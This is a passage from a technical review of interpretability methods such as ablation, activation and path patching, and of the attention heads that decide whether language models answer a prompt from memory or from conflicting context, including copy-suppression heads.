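Resampling keeps the head's output closer to values that occur naturally, but it makes the measurement noisier. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation because the results varied substantially between replacements.

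### Scaling a component's output

An analyst can also multiply a head's output by a number α. A value of 0 removes the head, 1 leaves it unchanged, and larger values strengthen it. If α is 2 for head A and the other components' outputs stay the same, the logit difference rises from +1.0 to +2.5. The actual result may differ, for the same reasons as in ablation.

Ortu and colleagues used a narrower version that changes a single attention weight:

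a_ij ← α · a_ij

On the Poland prompt, i would be the final position and j the position of "London". The head then takes more from "London" and the same amount as before from every other word. This raises the score of "London" if the head copies the word and lowers it if the head suppresses it.

Scaling a component shows whether it can control the answer, but is weaker evidence about what it does at its normal strength. Ortu and colleagues tried α values of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and kept 5, which produced the most remembered answers. They multiplied by α after the softmax, so the attention weights no longer summed to 1. A weight of 0.6 on "London" would become 3, which no ordinary prompt could produce.

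### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second prompt chosen for contrast. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) sets out the usual steps. The analyst runs the model on a clean prompt and saves the output of the component under study, then runs it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one key fact and leads to a different answer. In a third run, again on the corrupted prompt, the analyst inserts the saved output. The standard score is the share of the clean behaviour that comes back:

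recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the toy model's logit difference (LD) is +1.0 on the Poland prompt and −2.0 on the corrupted one. If inserting A's saved output raises the LD from −2.0 to −0.8, then A recovers 1.2 of the 3.0 points, or 40%.

Patching can also be done in reverse. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes inserting a component's corrupted output into the clean run to measure how much of the answer is lost without its normal output. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the answer London on its own, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one changes little.

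The contrast prompt determines which components the method can find. Changing "London" to "Rome" in the first sentence leaves Warsaw as the remembered answer, so the patching picks out components that carry the city named in the context. Changing "Poland" to "France" throughout keeps London in the context but makes Paris the remembered answer, so the patching picks out components that retrieve the capital from memory. Changing "London" to "Warsaw" removes the conflict, so the patching might pick out a component either because it carries London or because it responds to the disagreement between context and memory.

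Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, write that the contrast prompt "defines the task to a large extent", and that the same is true of the metric. A change in the logit difference does not show which of the two logits changed, and it leaves out any third answer. Reporting the two logits separately, along with the word the model produces, would remove most of this ambiguity.

### Path patching

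When an analyst patches head A, every later component receives the change. Path patching restricts the change to one connection, such as the one from A to B. The analyst recomputes B as if A had produced its corrupted output, while everything else receives A's original output. In the toy example, suppose B reacts directly to A and a corrupted A behaves like a removed one. B's contribution then moves from −0.8 to −0.1, A still adds +1.5, and the feed-forward layers, held fixed, add +0.3. The logit difference rises to +1.7, so part of A's influence on the answer passes through B and reduces the model's preference for London.

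Jin and colleagues used a version in which the connection leads from one head to the final output:

1. They ran the model on a prompt such as the Poland one and saved the output of every head.
2. They replaced the false city with a placeholder for an unknown word, ran the model again and saved the heads' outputs once more.
3. They ran the original prompt a second time with every head held at its value from step 1, except the head under study, which they set to its value from step 2.

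The head's score for the context answer is the average of

(P(London) − P(Warsaw)) in the original run − (P(London) − P(Warsaw)) in the patched run

A positive score means the head normally favours the city in the context. Because the other heads are frozen, self-repair by heads does not affect the score. The description mentions freezing only the heads, so feed-forward layers may still react to the change, and the score would then include indirect effects as well as the direct one.

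They first tried a score based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each head, but dropped it because a head's gradient also reflects the influence of other heads. Path patching avoids that problem, but freezing most of the model and changing one part creates a combination of internal values that no single prompt would produce. The result therefore measures the effect of one route in isolation, and routes may interact when the whole model runs.

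### Faster approximations and benchmarks

Exact patching requires a separate run for each component, and far more runs for each connection between components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

effect ≈ (c_corrupted − c_clean) · ∂LD/∂c

The first factor is how much the component's output differs between the two prompts, and the second is how sensitive the logit difference is to that output. The estimate is exact only if the rest of the model responds linearly to changes in that output, so it can fail when the change is large. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with a different signal, which it passes backwards layer by layer.

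The estimate's accuracy depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots. In one, the correlation was 0.946. In the other, the estimated effect of changing the direction named in an instruction was positive and larger than for any other change, but the exact effect was negative.

Mueller and colleagues built a benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare such methods on the same tasks. Each method ranks the connections in a model by importance. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked ones, replaces the others with their values from a contrast prompt, and measures how much of the original behaviour survives:

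f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C the model with only the selected connections intact, N the full model, and ∅ the model with every component replaced. They computed f for ten selections, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and reported its average distance from 1, so a lower score is better. This score suits research on conflicts better than their other one because it counts components that oppose the answer as well as those that support it, while the other is higher for methods that find only the components that help.

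The table gives part of the results. In the names task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The last column comes from a model trained to use a known set of connections. In that column, higher scores are better, and 0.5 is the score expected from guessing.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known connections |
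|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| The same with integrated gradients (on inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average across all the tasks and models. Exact patching was best on GPT-2 small but, surprisingly, far behind its own approximation elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow. Exact patching also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when the benchmark removes many together. For instance, if two heads can stand in for each other, removing either one does little, but removing both changes the answer.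 The approximations share this weakness, so it cannot explain the whole gap.

Whole components scored poorly partly because of how the benchmark counts size. Selecting one head counts as selecting every connection that leaves it, so these selections can never be as small as selections of individual connections. The low scores are therefore only weak evidence against studies that rank heads. Replacement values from contrast prompts also beat averages. On the names task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching scored 0.03 with contrast values and 0.29 with averages, where lower is better. However, the benchmark also uses contrast values to judge the selections, which gives an advantage to methods that use them.

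Researchers have since improved on these scores by combining methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark, in which merging several rankings and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well. A single ranking from one method may therefore include some components only because of noise.

None of the benchmark's four tasks involves a knowledge conflict. The names and multiple-choice tasks give the answer in the prompt, and the arithmetic and school science tasks give no false answer that competes with memory. The methods could rank differently on the Poland prompt, where some components raise London's score while others raise Warsaw's or lower London's.

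## Attention heads that carry the remembered or the context answer

The first experiments on individual components in a knowledge conflict were on attention heads, because both answers depend on them. Researchers use "recall" for retrieving Warsaw from the weights and "copying" for taking London from the prompt.

### Recall and copying

Recall relies on feed-forward layers that enrich the subject's vector and on later heads that extract the attribute. According to *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), early attention heads first gather the parts of a name into the vector at its last token, so the final token of "Burkina Faso" comes to represent the whole country. The extracting heads also attend more to the subject when it is familiar to the model. This might give a familiar country's capital a higher score, which would help explain the frequency effect, but the experiments concerned hallucination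 and refusal, not conflicts between memory and context.

The best-known copying components are induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and raises the score of the word that followed it. If a model has begun its reply with "The capital of Poland is", an induction head can match those words to the opening sentence and copy London. Directly after "A:", the head has no similar earlier text to match, so a head that fetches London at that point must use the meaning of the question.

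*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests which of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B copy a name from the prompt. The experiments used 100 names in five templates, such as "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?", and let the final position read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. Windows in the first half of the network never produced the name. In the second half, layers around the 20th and a group near the end did most of the copying, while those around the 24th contributed little. Blocking attention to the name caused the most failures in the same two groups. The logit lens also placed the separation between context and remembered answers in the second half, although nothing in the copying prompts competed with the name.

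Copying can draw on memory too. He and colleagues stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but the final position could still read it directly. Almost half the time, the model gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". That name does not appear in the prompt, so it must have come from the weights.

The context can also interfere with recall before any late head extracts an answer. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* reports an experiment that blocked attention from the subject's tokens to the retrieved text, from the first layer up to a chosen cutoff. For subjects named in text, this moved the answers strongly towards memory. The proposed explanation is that early attention to the context makes the feed-forward layers add less information about the subject, which leaves less for later heads to extract. This suggests that the model does not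 always compute both answers and then choose between them.

### One memory head in Pythia-1.4B

Yu and colleagues looked for heads that favour one answer among the 384 in Pythia-1.4B (24 layers of 16). They selected 200 of their capitals prompts, 100 that the model had answered from memory and 100 from the context, spread evenly over the ten frequency groups. They used direct logit attribution to measure each head's contribution to the logit difference. The contributions varied between batches of five prompts, but some heads consistently favoured one answer.

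They then scaled the outputs of these candidates by a factor α and kept the heads that changed the most answers in the intended direction. The strongest effect came from head 15.7 (layer 15, head 7), which they called a memory head. With α at −0.7, the model switched to the context answer on 86% of the prompts it had answered from memory. An appendix lists α for this head as −1.5 instead.

A negative factor reverses the head's contribution instead of just removing it. If head 15.7 normally gives Warsaw a 2-point advantage over London, then multiplying its output by −0.7 gives London a 1.4-point advantage, a change of 3.4 points before any effects from later components. The experiment shows how much this head can change the answer, which may be more than it ordinarily does.

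Over all 62,992 prompts, the same change raised context answers from 26% to about 86% and cut remembered answers from 43% to 4%. It also removed the frequency effect. The fall in remembered answers accounts for 39 of the 60 points gained. The other 21 points are the net gain from prompts where the model had previously named neither city. Many of the replies that named neither city repeated the country instead, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda".

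Turning the head down also changed how replies began. The number starting with "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 gave the context answer. Once a reply repeats the opening sentence this far, an induction head has the match it needs to copy the false city. The intervention may therefore have worked partly by changing how the model began its reply. Yu and colleagues suggest that the intervention makes the model attend more to the prompt and copy it, but say that this needs further experiments.

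Pushing the model towards memory was harder than pushing it towards context. Strengthening head 15.7 raised remembered answers only from 43% to about 50%, and weakening the chosen context head achieved little more. Strengthening the context head raised context answers by about 12 percentage points and lowered remembered ones by about 20. (The paper places this head in layer 19 but gives its number inconsistently.) The asymmetry may be because feed-forward layers store much of the knowledge, so scaling attention alone cannot supply it.

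Yu and colleagues examined head 15.7's W_OV matrix, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a word. They used singular value decomposition to break the matrix into directions that the head can write to the residual stream, ordered by strength. They then used the unembedding matrix to list the words each direction promotes. One direction promoted "Italian", "Italy", "Naples" and "pasta", and another promoted "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens". The context head's directions had no clear theme. Head 15.7 seems to supply geographical associations, with no sign that it tracks whether a statement is true.

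The geographical head was of little use for other kinds of fact, as expected. Yu and colleagues tried the same heads and scaling factors on CounterFact, a dataset that covers many subjects and includes false statements such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google". Context and remembered answers both became less common, and more replies contained neither. Using a different sample of capitals prompts, they also found another head, 11.11. Scaling it had a similar effect, but its directions were harder to interpret. At least two heads in this model can therefore shift answers about capitals, and the choice of prompts partly determines which one a search finds.

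### PH3: ranking and pruning heads

Jin and colleagues moved from single heads to groups of heads. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking the final position's attention to the false city ("London") made the remembered answer more likely, while blocking its attention to the country in the opening sentence ("Poland") made that answer less likely. The model thus seems to get both answers from the same sentence, extracting the remembered one from "Poland" and copying the context one from "London".

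The mechanism that produces the remembered answer can also change. When a true sentence preceded the false one, GPT-2 XL gave the remembered answer 97.6% of the time, but it copied the city from the true sentence instead of extracting it from the country.

Their method for controlling the choice is called PH3, short for Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing. It works as follows:

1. Path patching, with a placeholder in place of London, gives each head a score for the context answer.
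2. A second round gives each head a score for the remembered answer. This time the placeholder replaces Poland in both sentences, and London stays. The score is the average fall in P(Warsaw) − P(London) when the head takes its output from the altered prompt.
3. To favour memory, the method sets to zero the outputs of the heads with the most negative memory scores. To favour the context, it does the same with the most negative context scores.
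4. A test on 200 prompts selects the share of heads to remove, from six options between 1% and 15%. About 5% usually worked well, which is 60 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL.

The tests covered GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, and two models each from the OPT, Pythia and Llama 2 families. On questions about capitals, pruning heads to favor memory raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and pruning to favor context raised the average share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The reported gains of 44.0% and 38.5% are therefore percentage-point differences. The shares are out of all answers, including those that name neither city.

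In GPT-2 XL, pruning attention heads to favor memory produced 97.9% remembered answers, 0.6% context answers and 1.5% others. The remembered answer was available in nearly every run, as a contest between memory and context predicts. If the model used a switch instead, it should give neither city once the copying heads are gone.

The pruned heads could in principle include the one that controls the switch. However, the scores came from runs in which every other head was frozen, so they would largely exclude the effect of an early head that acts through later ones. The prompts also covered only capitals the model knew, so the result does not rule out a switch for less familiar facts.

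Jin and colleagues identified the heads using only questions about capitals, then pruned the same heads for other questions. The table shows their results averaged over the eight models.

| Question | Remembered answers, before and after pruning for memory | Context answers, before and after pruning for context |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 49.7% → 93.7% | 50.3% → 88.8% |
| Official language | 27.2% → 71.2% | 72.7% → 86.7% |
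| Country of a city | 37.5% → 54.7% | 62.5% → 87.6% |
| Continent of a country | 28.4% → 54.9% | 71.5% → 79.5% |

They conclude that these memory and context heads are universal, not specific to one kind of fact. But all four questions are about geography, so the tests do not address the failure on CounterFact. Some individual results were also poor, which the averages do not show. In OPT-1.3B, pruning for context *lowered* context answers about continents from 80.8% to 44.1%. Remembered answers fell to 1.6%, so more than half of the answers were neither. When a language model rewrote the false sentence about a capital as a longer document, pruning for context slightly lowered Pythia-12B's share of context answers, from 35.4% to 33.3%.

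PH3 also helped with ordinary retrieval. Jin and colleagues gave three models real search questions, each with five retrieved passages, at least one of which was relevant. Pruning 3% of the heads raised recall of the correct answer by an average of 4.8 percentage points. They report a gain of 6.2 points in the main text, but that figure matches the results for pruning combined with an instruction to use the context. The instruction alone added about 2.4 points. They did not measure how pruning affects the models' other abilities, and they acknowledge that the removed heads may have other functions.

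### In-context and parametric heads in newer models

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to longer passages and more recent instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Its main dataset, NQ-Swap, contains 4,746 questions based on real Google searches, each with a Wikipedia passage in which a false answer replaces the true one.

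Their method, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the logit of the chosen answer and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each step according to what the inputs contributed. A head's relevance R is the total of the positive shares that reach its output. The score for head h compares two situations:

D(h) = average R(context answer, with the false passage) − average R(remembered answer, with no passage)

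The 100 heads with the highest scores were labelled "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest "parametric heads". Each group makes up roughly 10% to 15% of a model's heads.

Removing either group of heads weakened the ability it was thought to support. In Llama 3.1, zeroing the top 20 heads of the relevant type cut recall by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and whether the prompt included a passage. Removing randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Heads identified on NQ-Swap also mattered on TriviaQA, so these groups are less tied to one subject than head 15.7 was.

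Removing parametric heads had little effect on answers from a passage, and it slightly helped the model follow false passages. But removing in-context heads also hurt answers from memory, when there was no passage to read. Kahardipraja and colleagues attribute this to in-context heads that process the question. They separated these "task heads" from "retrieval heads", which copy words from the passage, by checking whether a head's relevance came from the question or from the answer in the passage. Question processing peaked in the middle layers, and answer retrieval peaked later.

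When the passages were false, removing in-context heads made the models recover more of the original answers, and removing parametric heads strengthened the false ones. Individual replies were less predictable. One passage named Jacques Cousteau as the writer of "Knockin' on Heaven's Door", and the intact Llama 3.1 repeated his name. After in-context heads were removed, it produced a vague sentence about the song's credits that named neither Cousteau nor the real writer, Bob Dylan. The model may not have retrieved Dylan, or the removed heads may have included some it needed to understand the question.

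To test what each type of head carries, Kahardipraja and colleagues used biographies of 4,255 notable people and three interventions:

- For task heads, they saved the heads' outputs after a question such as "At which date was he born?" and inserted them into a biography with no question.
- For parametric heads, they saved outputs from an unfinished statement about one person and inserted them into a question about someone else. After "John Backus was born in", for example, the inserted outputs led Llama 3.1 to call the actress Helena Bonham Carter a computer scientist.
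- For retrieval heads, they placed the title of a poem at a random point in a biography and increased the heads' attention to it.

The table shows recall of the intended answer, with the result for randomly chosen heads in brackets.

| Type of head | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task heads | 94.8% (18.0%) | 88.5% (9.5%) | 88.0% (7.5%) |
| Parametric heads | 38.8% (6.7%) | 44.0% (13.0%) | 34.8% (6.8%) |
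| Retrieval heads | 93.5% (15.9%) | 97.0% (8.6%) | 87.4% (3.9%) |

The Backus example suggests that a parametric head can carry several facts about a person, since the inserted outputs produced an occupation when the statement required a birthplace. Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that parametric heads may score lower because different heads deal with different areas of knowledge. Using 100 of these heads instead of 50 raised Llama 3.1's recall of birth dates from 13.3% to 37.4%, which fits that explanation. The geographical content of head 15.7 also fits it.

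Some of the interventions were extreme. For retrieval heads, the experimenters added 5 to the attention scores on the title before the softmax and then multiplied them by 1,000. The results show that these heads can copy almost any text, but they might not do so under ordinary conditions.

### Tracing an answer to its source

If retrieval heads do the copying, their activity should show whether an answer came from the passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how strongly each retrieval head's output at the final position favoured the answer's first token. They then trained a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each of these measurements by a learned weight and adds them up. A high total indicates that the token was copied from the passage.

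The probe distinguished context answers from remembered ones with an AUC between 94% and 98%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen context answer scores higher than a randomly chosen remembered one, so guessing would give 50%. For example, if Llama 3.1 is given a passage about the Llama language model and asked where "llama" originates from, it might answer "Meta" or "South America". The probe classified "Meta" as coming from the passage and "South America" from memory.

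The same heads can also be used to locate the answer in the passage. For each position, the method adds up the retrieval heads' attention weights, each multiplied by that head's probe weight and its logit-lens value, and picks the position with the highest total. It found the right token 97% of the time in Llama 3.1, 96% in Mistral and 84% in Gemma 2. Relevance propagation did better, at 96% to 99%, but needs an extra backward pass.

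A probe can also identify an answer's source from the residual stream without singling out any heads. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained theirs on prompts with only one source: either the passage omitted a name that the model knew, or it supplied one that the model did not know. Their best probes reached an F1 score of 0.96 (1 is perfect), while classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68. The high score shows that the two kinds of answer differ in the residual stream, but not how a model chooses between sources, because each prompt offered only one.

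### Separate routes and exclusive roles

The atlas compares heads across different prompts. *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) instead follows names through the layers while both kinds of knowledge are present. Its entity-aware probe can look for a name chosen after training, whereas an ordinary linear probe recognises only the attributes it was trained on. Special tokens mark the name to look for, and a small trained change to the model's weights processes those markers. The change is a rank-8 LoRA update, which adds to a weight matrix the product of two much narrower matrices with an inner dimension of 8.

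After checking that the probe could detect newly specified names, the study used it to follow conflicting and matching information through the layers. Different sets of heads moved contextual and parametric knowledge between tokens. Conflicting information remained detectable across the layers, while matching information gradually accumulated, and the amount accumulated determined how much it influenced the output.

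The study also found that attention competition occurs only within each kind of knowledge. More attention to "London" within one head means less to something else, but if separate heads carry London and Warsaw, more attention to one city's source does not reduce attention to the other's. The model would then have to resolve the conflict after the heads have added their outputs to the residual stream, as in the contest between scores. This is hard to reconcile with the finding in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* that early attention to the context weakens recall. The two findings could both be true if the weakened signal is still strong enough for a probe to detect, since a probe can find information that no longer has much effect on the answer.

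Separate sets of memory and context heads would not mean that each head has only one role. Jin and colleagues first proposed that the two types might be mutually exclusive during a conflict, but they labeled only the top 5% of heads on each score, which gives little information about the rest. The atlas has the same limitation because it labels only the two ends of a continuous ranking. It also counts only positive relevance, so it omits the effects of heads that suppress an answer.

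Kahardipraja and colleagues acknowledge that some heads in the middle of the ranking serve both purposes. The types they named also overlap, since some of Gemma 2's task heads scored as parametric. When the team inserted the question about a birth date using only the task heads that were also strong in-context heads, Gemma 2's recall fell from 99% to 22%. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse heads that carry contextual information and memory at the same time.

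## Attention heads that suppress copying from the prompt

A head can make the model answer Warsaw by lowering London's score, without retrieving Warsaw from the weights. Methods that rank heads by their effect on the gap between the two answers' scores can't distinguish such a head from one that raises Warsaw's score. These include the methods used in PH3 and by Yu and colleagues to find their memory head.

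### How lowering London's score lets Warsaw win

On the Poland prompt, suppression would take four steps:

1. Copying heads raise London's score at the final position, and recall raises Warsaw's. Suppose London is ahead.
2. A suppression head in a later layer puts most of its attention on an earlier word that the model is already about to predict. Here that word is "London" in the opening sentence.
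3. The head's W_OV matrix turns the vector at "London" into one that lowers London's logit.
4. If London loses more than its lead, the model answers Warsaw.

Warsaw escapes because it doesn't appear in the prompt, so the head has no earlier "Warsaw" to attend to.

Such heads counteract a common tendency to copy from the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that models give a higher logit to any token already in the prompt, even a random one, and calls this contextual entrainment. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency for whole sentences, including false ones, in 26 models. The tendency was weaker in larger models, and turning off 2% to 4% of the attention heads reduced it.

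*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) provided early evidence of heads that work against copying. It studied how GPT-2 small completes the names task, in which the prompt contains the answer and the model doesn't need to recall any facts. Some heads raised the right name's score, and others, which the paper calls Negative Name Mover Heads, lowered it. The paper speculates that the negative heads help the model hedge, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

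### Two heads in GPT-2 small

Ortu and colleagues found that such heads are active when the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. They turned 10,000 CounterFact statements into prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the remembered answer is Apple. GPT-2 small ranked the context answer above the remembered one on 96% of them. The researchers meant to keep only statements that the model completed correctly without the false sentence, but Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* that only 5,179 of the 10,000 met that condition. Part of the 96% may therefore reflect facts that the model had barely learned.

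Direct logit attribution identified a few important heads in the late layers. Four of them, L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 (the first number is the layer and the second the head), pushed strongly towards the context answer. Two others pushed against that answer, with L10H7 supplying 33% of the network's total push against it and L11H10 supplying 37%.

L10H7 and L11H10 attended mainly to "Google", as the copying heads did, rather than to the subject, "iPhone", where a head that recalls a fact might be expected to attend. They lowered the context answer's logit by an average of 1.13 and 1.05 points, more than any other head in the network. They contributed less to Apple's score than the average for their layers, so they favoured Apple only by lowering Google's score.

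Removing both heads cut remembered answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, so about five in six of these answers depended on the two heads. Ortu and colleagues then multiplied each head's attention to the contradicting word by 5, which raised remembered answers to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) raised remembered answers from 30% to about 50%.

In GPT-2 small, multiplying by 5 would lower the contradicting word's logit by a further 8.7 points (4 × (1.13 + 1.05)) if each head's whole effect came from that word and no later component reacted. The fall from 4.13% to 0.65% therefore better reflects what the two heads ordinarily do on these prompts.

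### What L10H7 does in ordinary text

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues examined L10H7 on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the first "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". In another example, L10H7 helped stop the model from repeating "Adobe" where the text continued with "passwords".

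They looked for this behaviour in the head's weights, which do not depend on any particular prompt. To test what the head writes, they supposed that it attended to a single word w and calculated its effect on every logit:

W_U · W_OV · e(w)

One test fed the head the first feed-forward layer's output for each word in GPT-2's vocabulary. For 84.70% of these words, the word itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a word, that word was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

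To test what L10H7 attends to, the researchers supposed that the model was about to predict a certain word and calculated how strongly the head would attend to each word in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of words, it would attend most strongly to the predicted word itself. This happened much less reliably when they replaced the prediction with the ordinary vector for the same word. The head therefore seems to respond to what the model is about to predict, not simply to similar words.

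They then stripped the head of everything but copy suppression. They kept its output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own scores. The share of the head's behaviour that survived is

1 − D_stripped / D_removed

where each D is the average distance (KL divergence) between the intact model's output probabilities and those after the change. For D_removed, they replaced the head's direct effect with its average. The result was 76.9%.

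That figure depends on the measure. When McDougall and colleagues instead used the absolute change in the model's prediction error, copy suppression accounted for 45%. Many other late heads also kept more than half of their effect when restricted in similar ways, though L10H7 scored highest. L10H7 also suppresses related forms of a word, often more than the word itself, such as "prison" after "prisons". It tends not to suppress function words such as "of" and "the".

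Copy suppression is also one source of self-repair. L11H10 partly backs up L10H7, because it has more to suppress when L10H7 has not suppressed a word. When the researchers removed the three main copying heads in the names task, reduced suppression by L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the compensation.

Copy suppression heads exist in several model families, but in Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) individual heads had much weaker effects. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads divide copy suppression among them. Liu and Chu's results allow another explanation, that larger models copy less and so have less to suppress.

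### Copying develops before suppression

McDougall and colleagues offer three possible reasons why models learn to suppress copying. The heads may prevent overconfidence, cancel crude copying by earlier layers, or correct a side effect of GPT-2 using the same matrix to read tokens and to score them. L10H7 makes the model less overconfident, whereas most heads make it more so, but this could be a by-product. They propose testing the second explanation by checking when copying and copy suppression appear during training.

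Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the names task using saved copies of Pythia models from different stages of training. The right answer is the name that appears once, but early in training the models preferred the name that appears twice. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, worse than guessing. Heads that copy the repeated name were already pushing the model towards it. The head that most suppresses this name in the finished model gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention. By step 3,000 it gave 85%, and the model's accuracy had begun to recover.

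Dahiya and Blondin also copied the finished head's parameters into the early model and changed nothing else. In three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, this closed 35% to 68% of the gap in logit difference between the early and finished models. The order fits the idea that suppression develops to correct copying, though they note that the training data could also explain it.

### False statements or any repeated word

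The results on the "Redefine" prompts may mean that the heads suppress words the model treats as false, or that they suppress any word the model is about to copy. These prompts cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the copied word is always false. The web text favours the second explanation, since repeating "love" or "Adobe" is not a false claim, but it does not test a stored fact.

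*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first reproduced most of Ortu and colleagues' results. It then replaced the false word in each prompt with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should make the model less likely to answer "Apple" if they suppress copying, but should make little difference if they suppress only falsehoods.

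Strengthening these heads makes GPT-2 small more accurate after a false statement but less accurate after a true one. After true statements, the share of correct answers fell steadily as the heads grew stronger. In GPT-2 small, it dropped below 90% when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention to the word by 5, and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at a multiplier of 10, and most of its wrong answers were "the" or "also".

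This is strong evidence against heads that target only falsehoods, but it does not rule out a milder preference for suppressing them. The losses on true statements were smaller than the gains on false ones, which could reflect such a preference. But recall and copying both support Apple when the statement is true, so suppression must overcome a larger lead to change the answer.

To check that the gains did not come from disturbing the network in general, Campregher and colleagues strengthened random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small. In four trials, the model mostly kept giving the context answer at factors up to 10. Above that, it sometimes gave neither answer. This control used false statements, so we can't tell from it how much any strong disturbance would contribute to the drop on true statements.

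They also varied the sentence structure, in case the heads depended on one grammatical pattern. The plain form is "iPhone was developed by Google". The other forms begin "Consider iPhone. It was developed by" and "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by". The table shows how often GPT-2 small gave the remembered answer in six of the nine combinations.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Normal attention | Multiplied by 5 | Multiplied by 10 |
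|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 4.1% | 50.3% | 52.7% |
| Consider | Consider | 0.5% | 29.0% | 44.8% |
| Many people know | Many people know | 0.1% | 29.9% | 33.0% |
| Plain | Consider | 6.0% | 61.8% | 39.2% |
| Consider | Plain | 21.9% | 76.5% | 54.3% |
| Many people know | Plain | 19.3% | 69.9% | 38.2% |

Strengthening the heads helped with every combination of sentence forms. A factor of 10 worked best when both sentences had the same form, which gave the model an exact pattern to continue, and a factor of 5 worked better when the forms differed. Rewording the first sentence could raise the share of remembered answers from 4% to about 20% without any change to the heads, so the 96% preference for context in the original experiment is partly due to verbatim repetition.

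### Answers copied from the subject

Some of the answers counted as remembered may have come from the prompt instead of memory. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the right answer, as in a question about who makes Microsoft Office. The intervention increases suppression only of the contradicting word, so the model can still copy "Microsoft" from the subject.

Campregher and colleagues separated the prompts whose subject hinted at the right answer by containing it from the rest. With the heads' attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 small gave the right answer on 71% of the prompts with a hint and 23% of those without. About five in six of the right answers therefore came from prompts with a hint. On 45% of the prompts without a hint, the model gave neither the right answer nor the false one.

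Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints. Only 28.6% of its prompts contained one, and on the rest, strengthening the heads raised the share of correct answers from about 30% to about 40%. Recall seems to have contributed more in this model, but the gain of about 10 points was half the 20 points that Ortu and colleagues found across all its prompts.

### Heads for particular kinds of answer

How much each head matters depends on the question. Campregher and colleagues grouped the prompts by the kind of subject and the kind of answer, then compared the heads' contributions. In GPT-2 small, changing the kind of answer made far more difference than changing the kind of subject, though these comparisons used only 124 prompts per group. The main heads' contributions varied in size, but each head always pushed the model toward the same source, either memory or context.

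In Pythia-6.9B, the differences were larger. L20H18, the head that most favoured the remembered answer, had a strong effect when the answer was a place or a language and a very weak one when it was an organisation. L21H7 showed the opposite pattern.

Two heads, L24H5 and L18H10, favoured the context answer on some prompts and the remembered answer on others. L24H5 favoured the context answer for places and the remembered answer for languages. Its contribution to the logit difference averaged 0.03 over the whole dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.78. L18H10's contribution averaged 0.00. Ranking heads by their average contribution would miss both, even though they matter on individual prompts.

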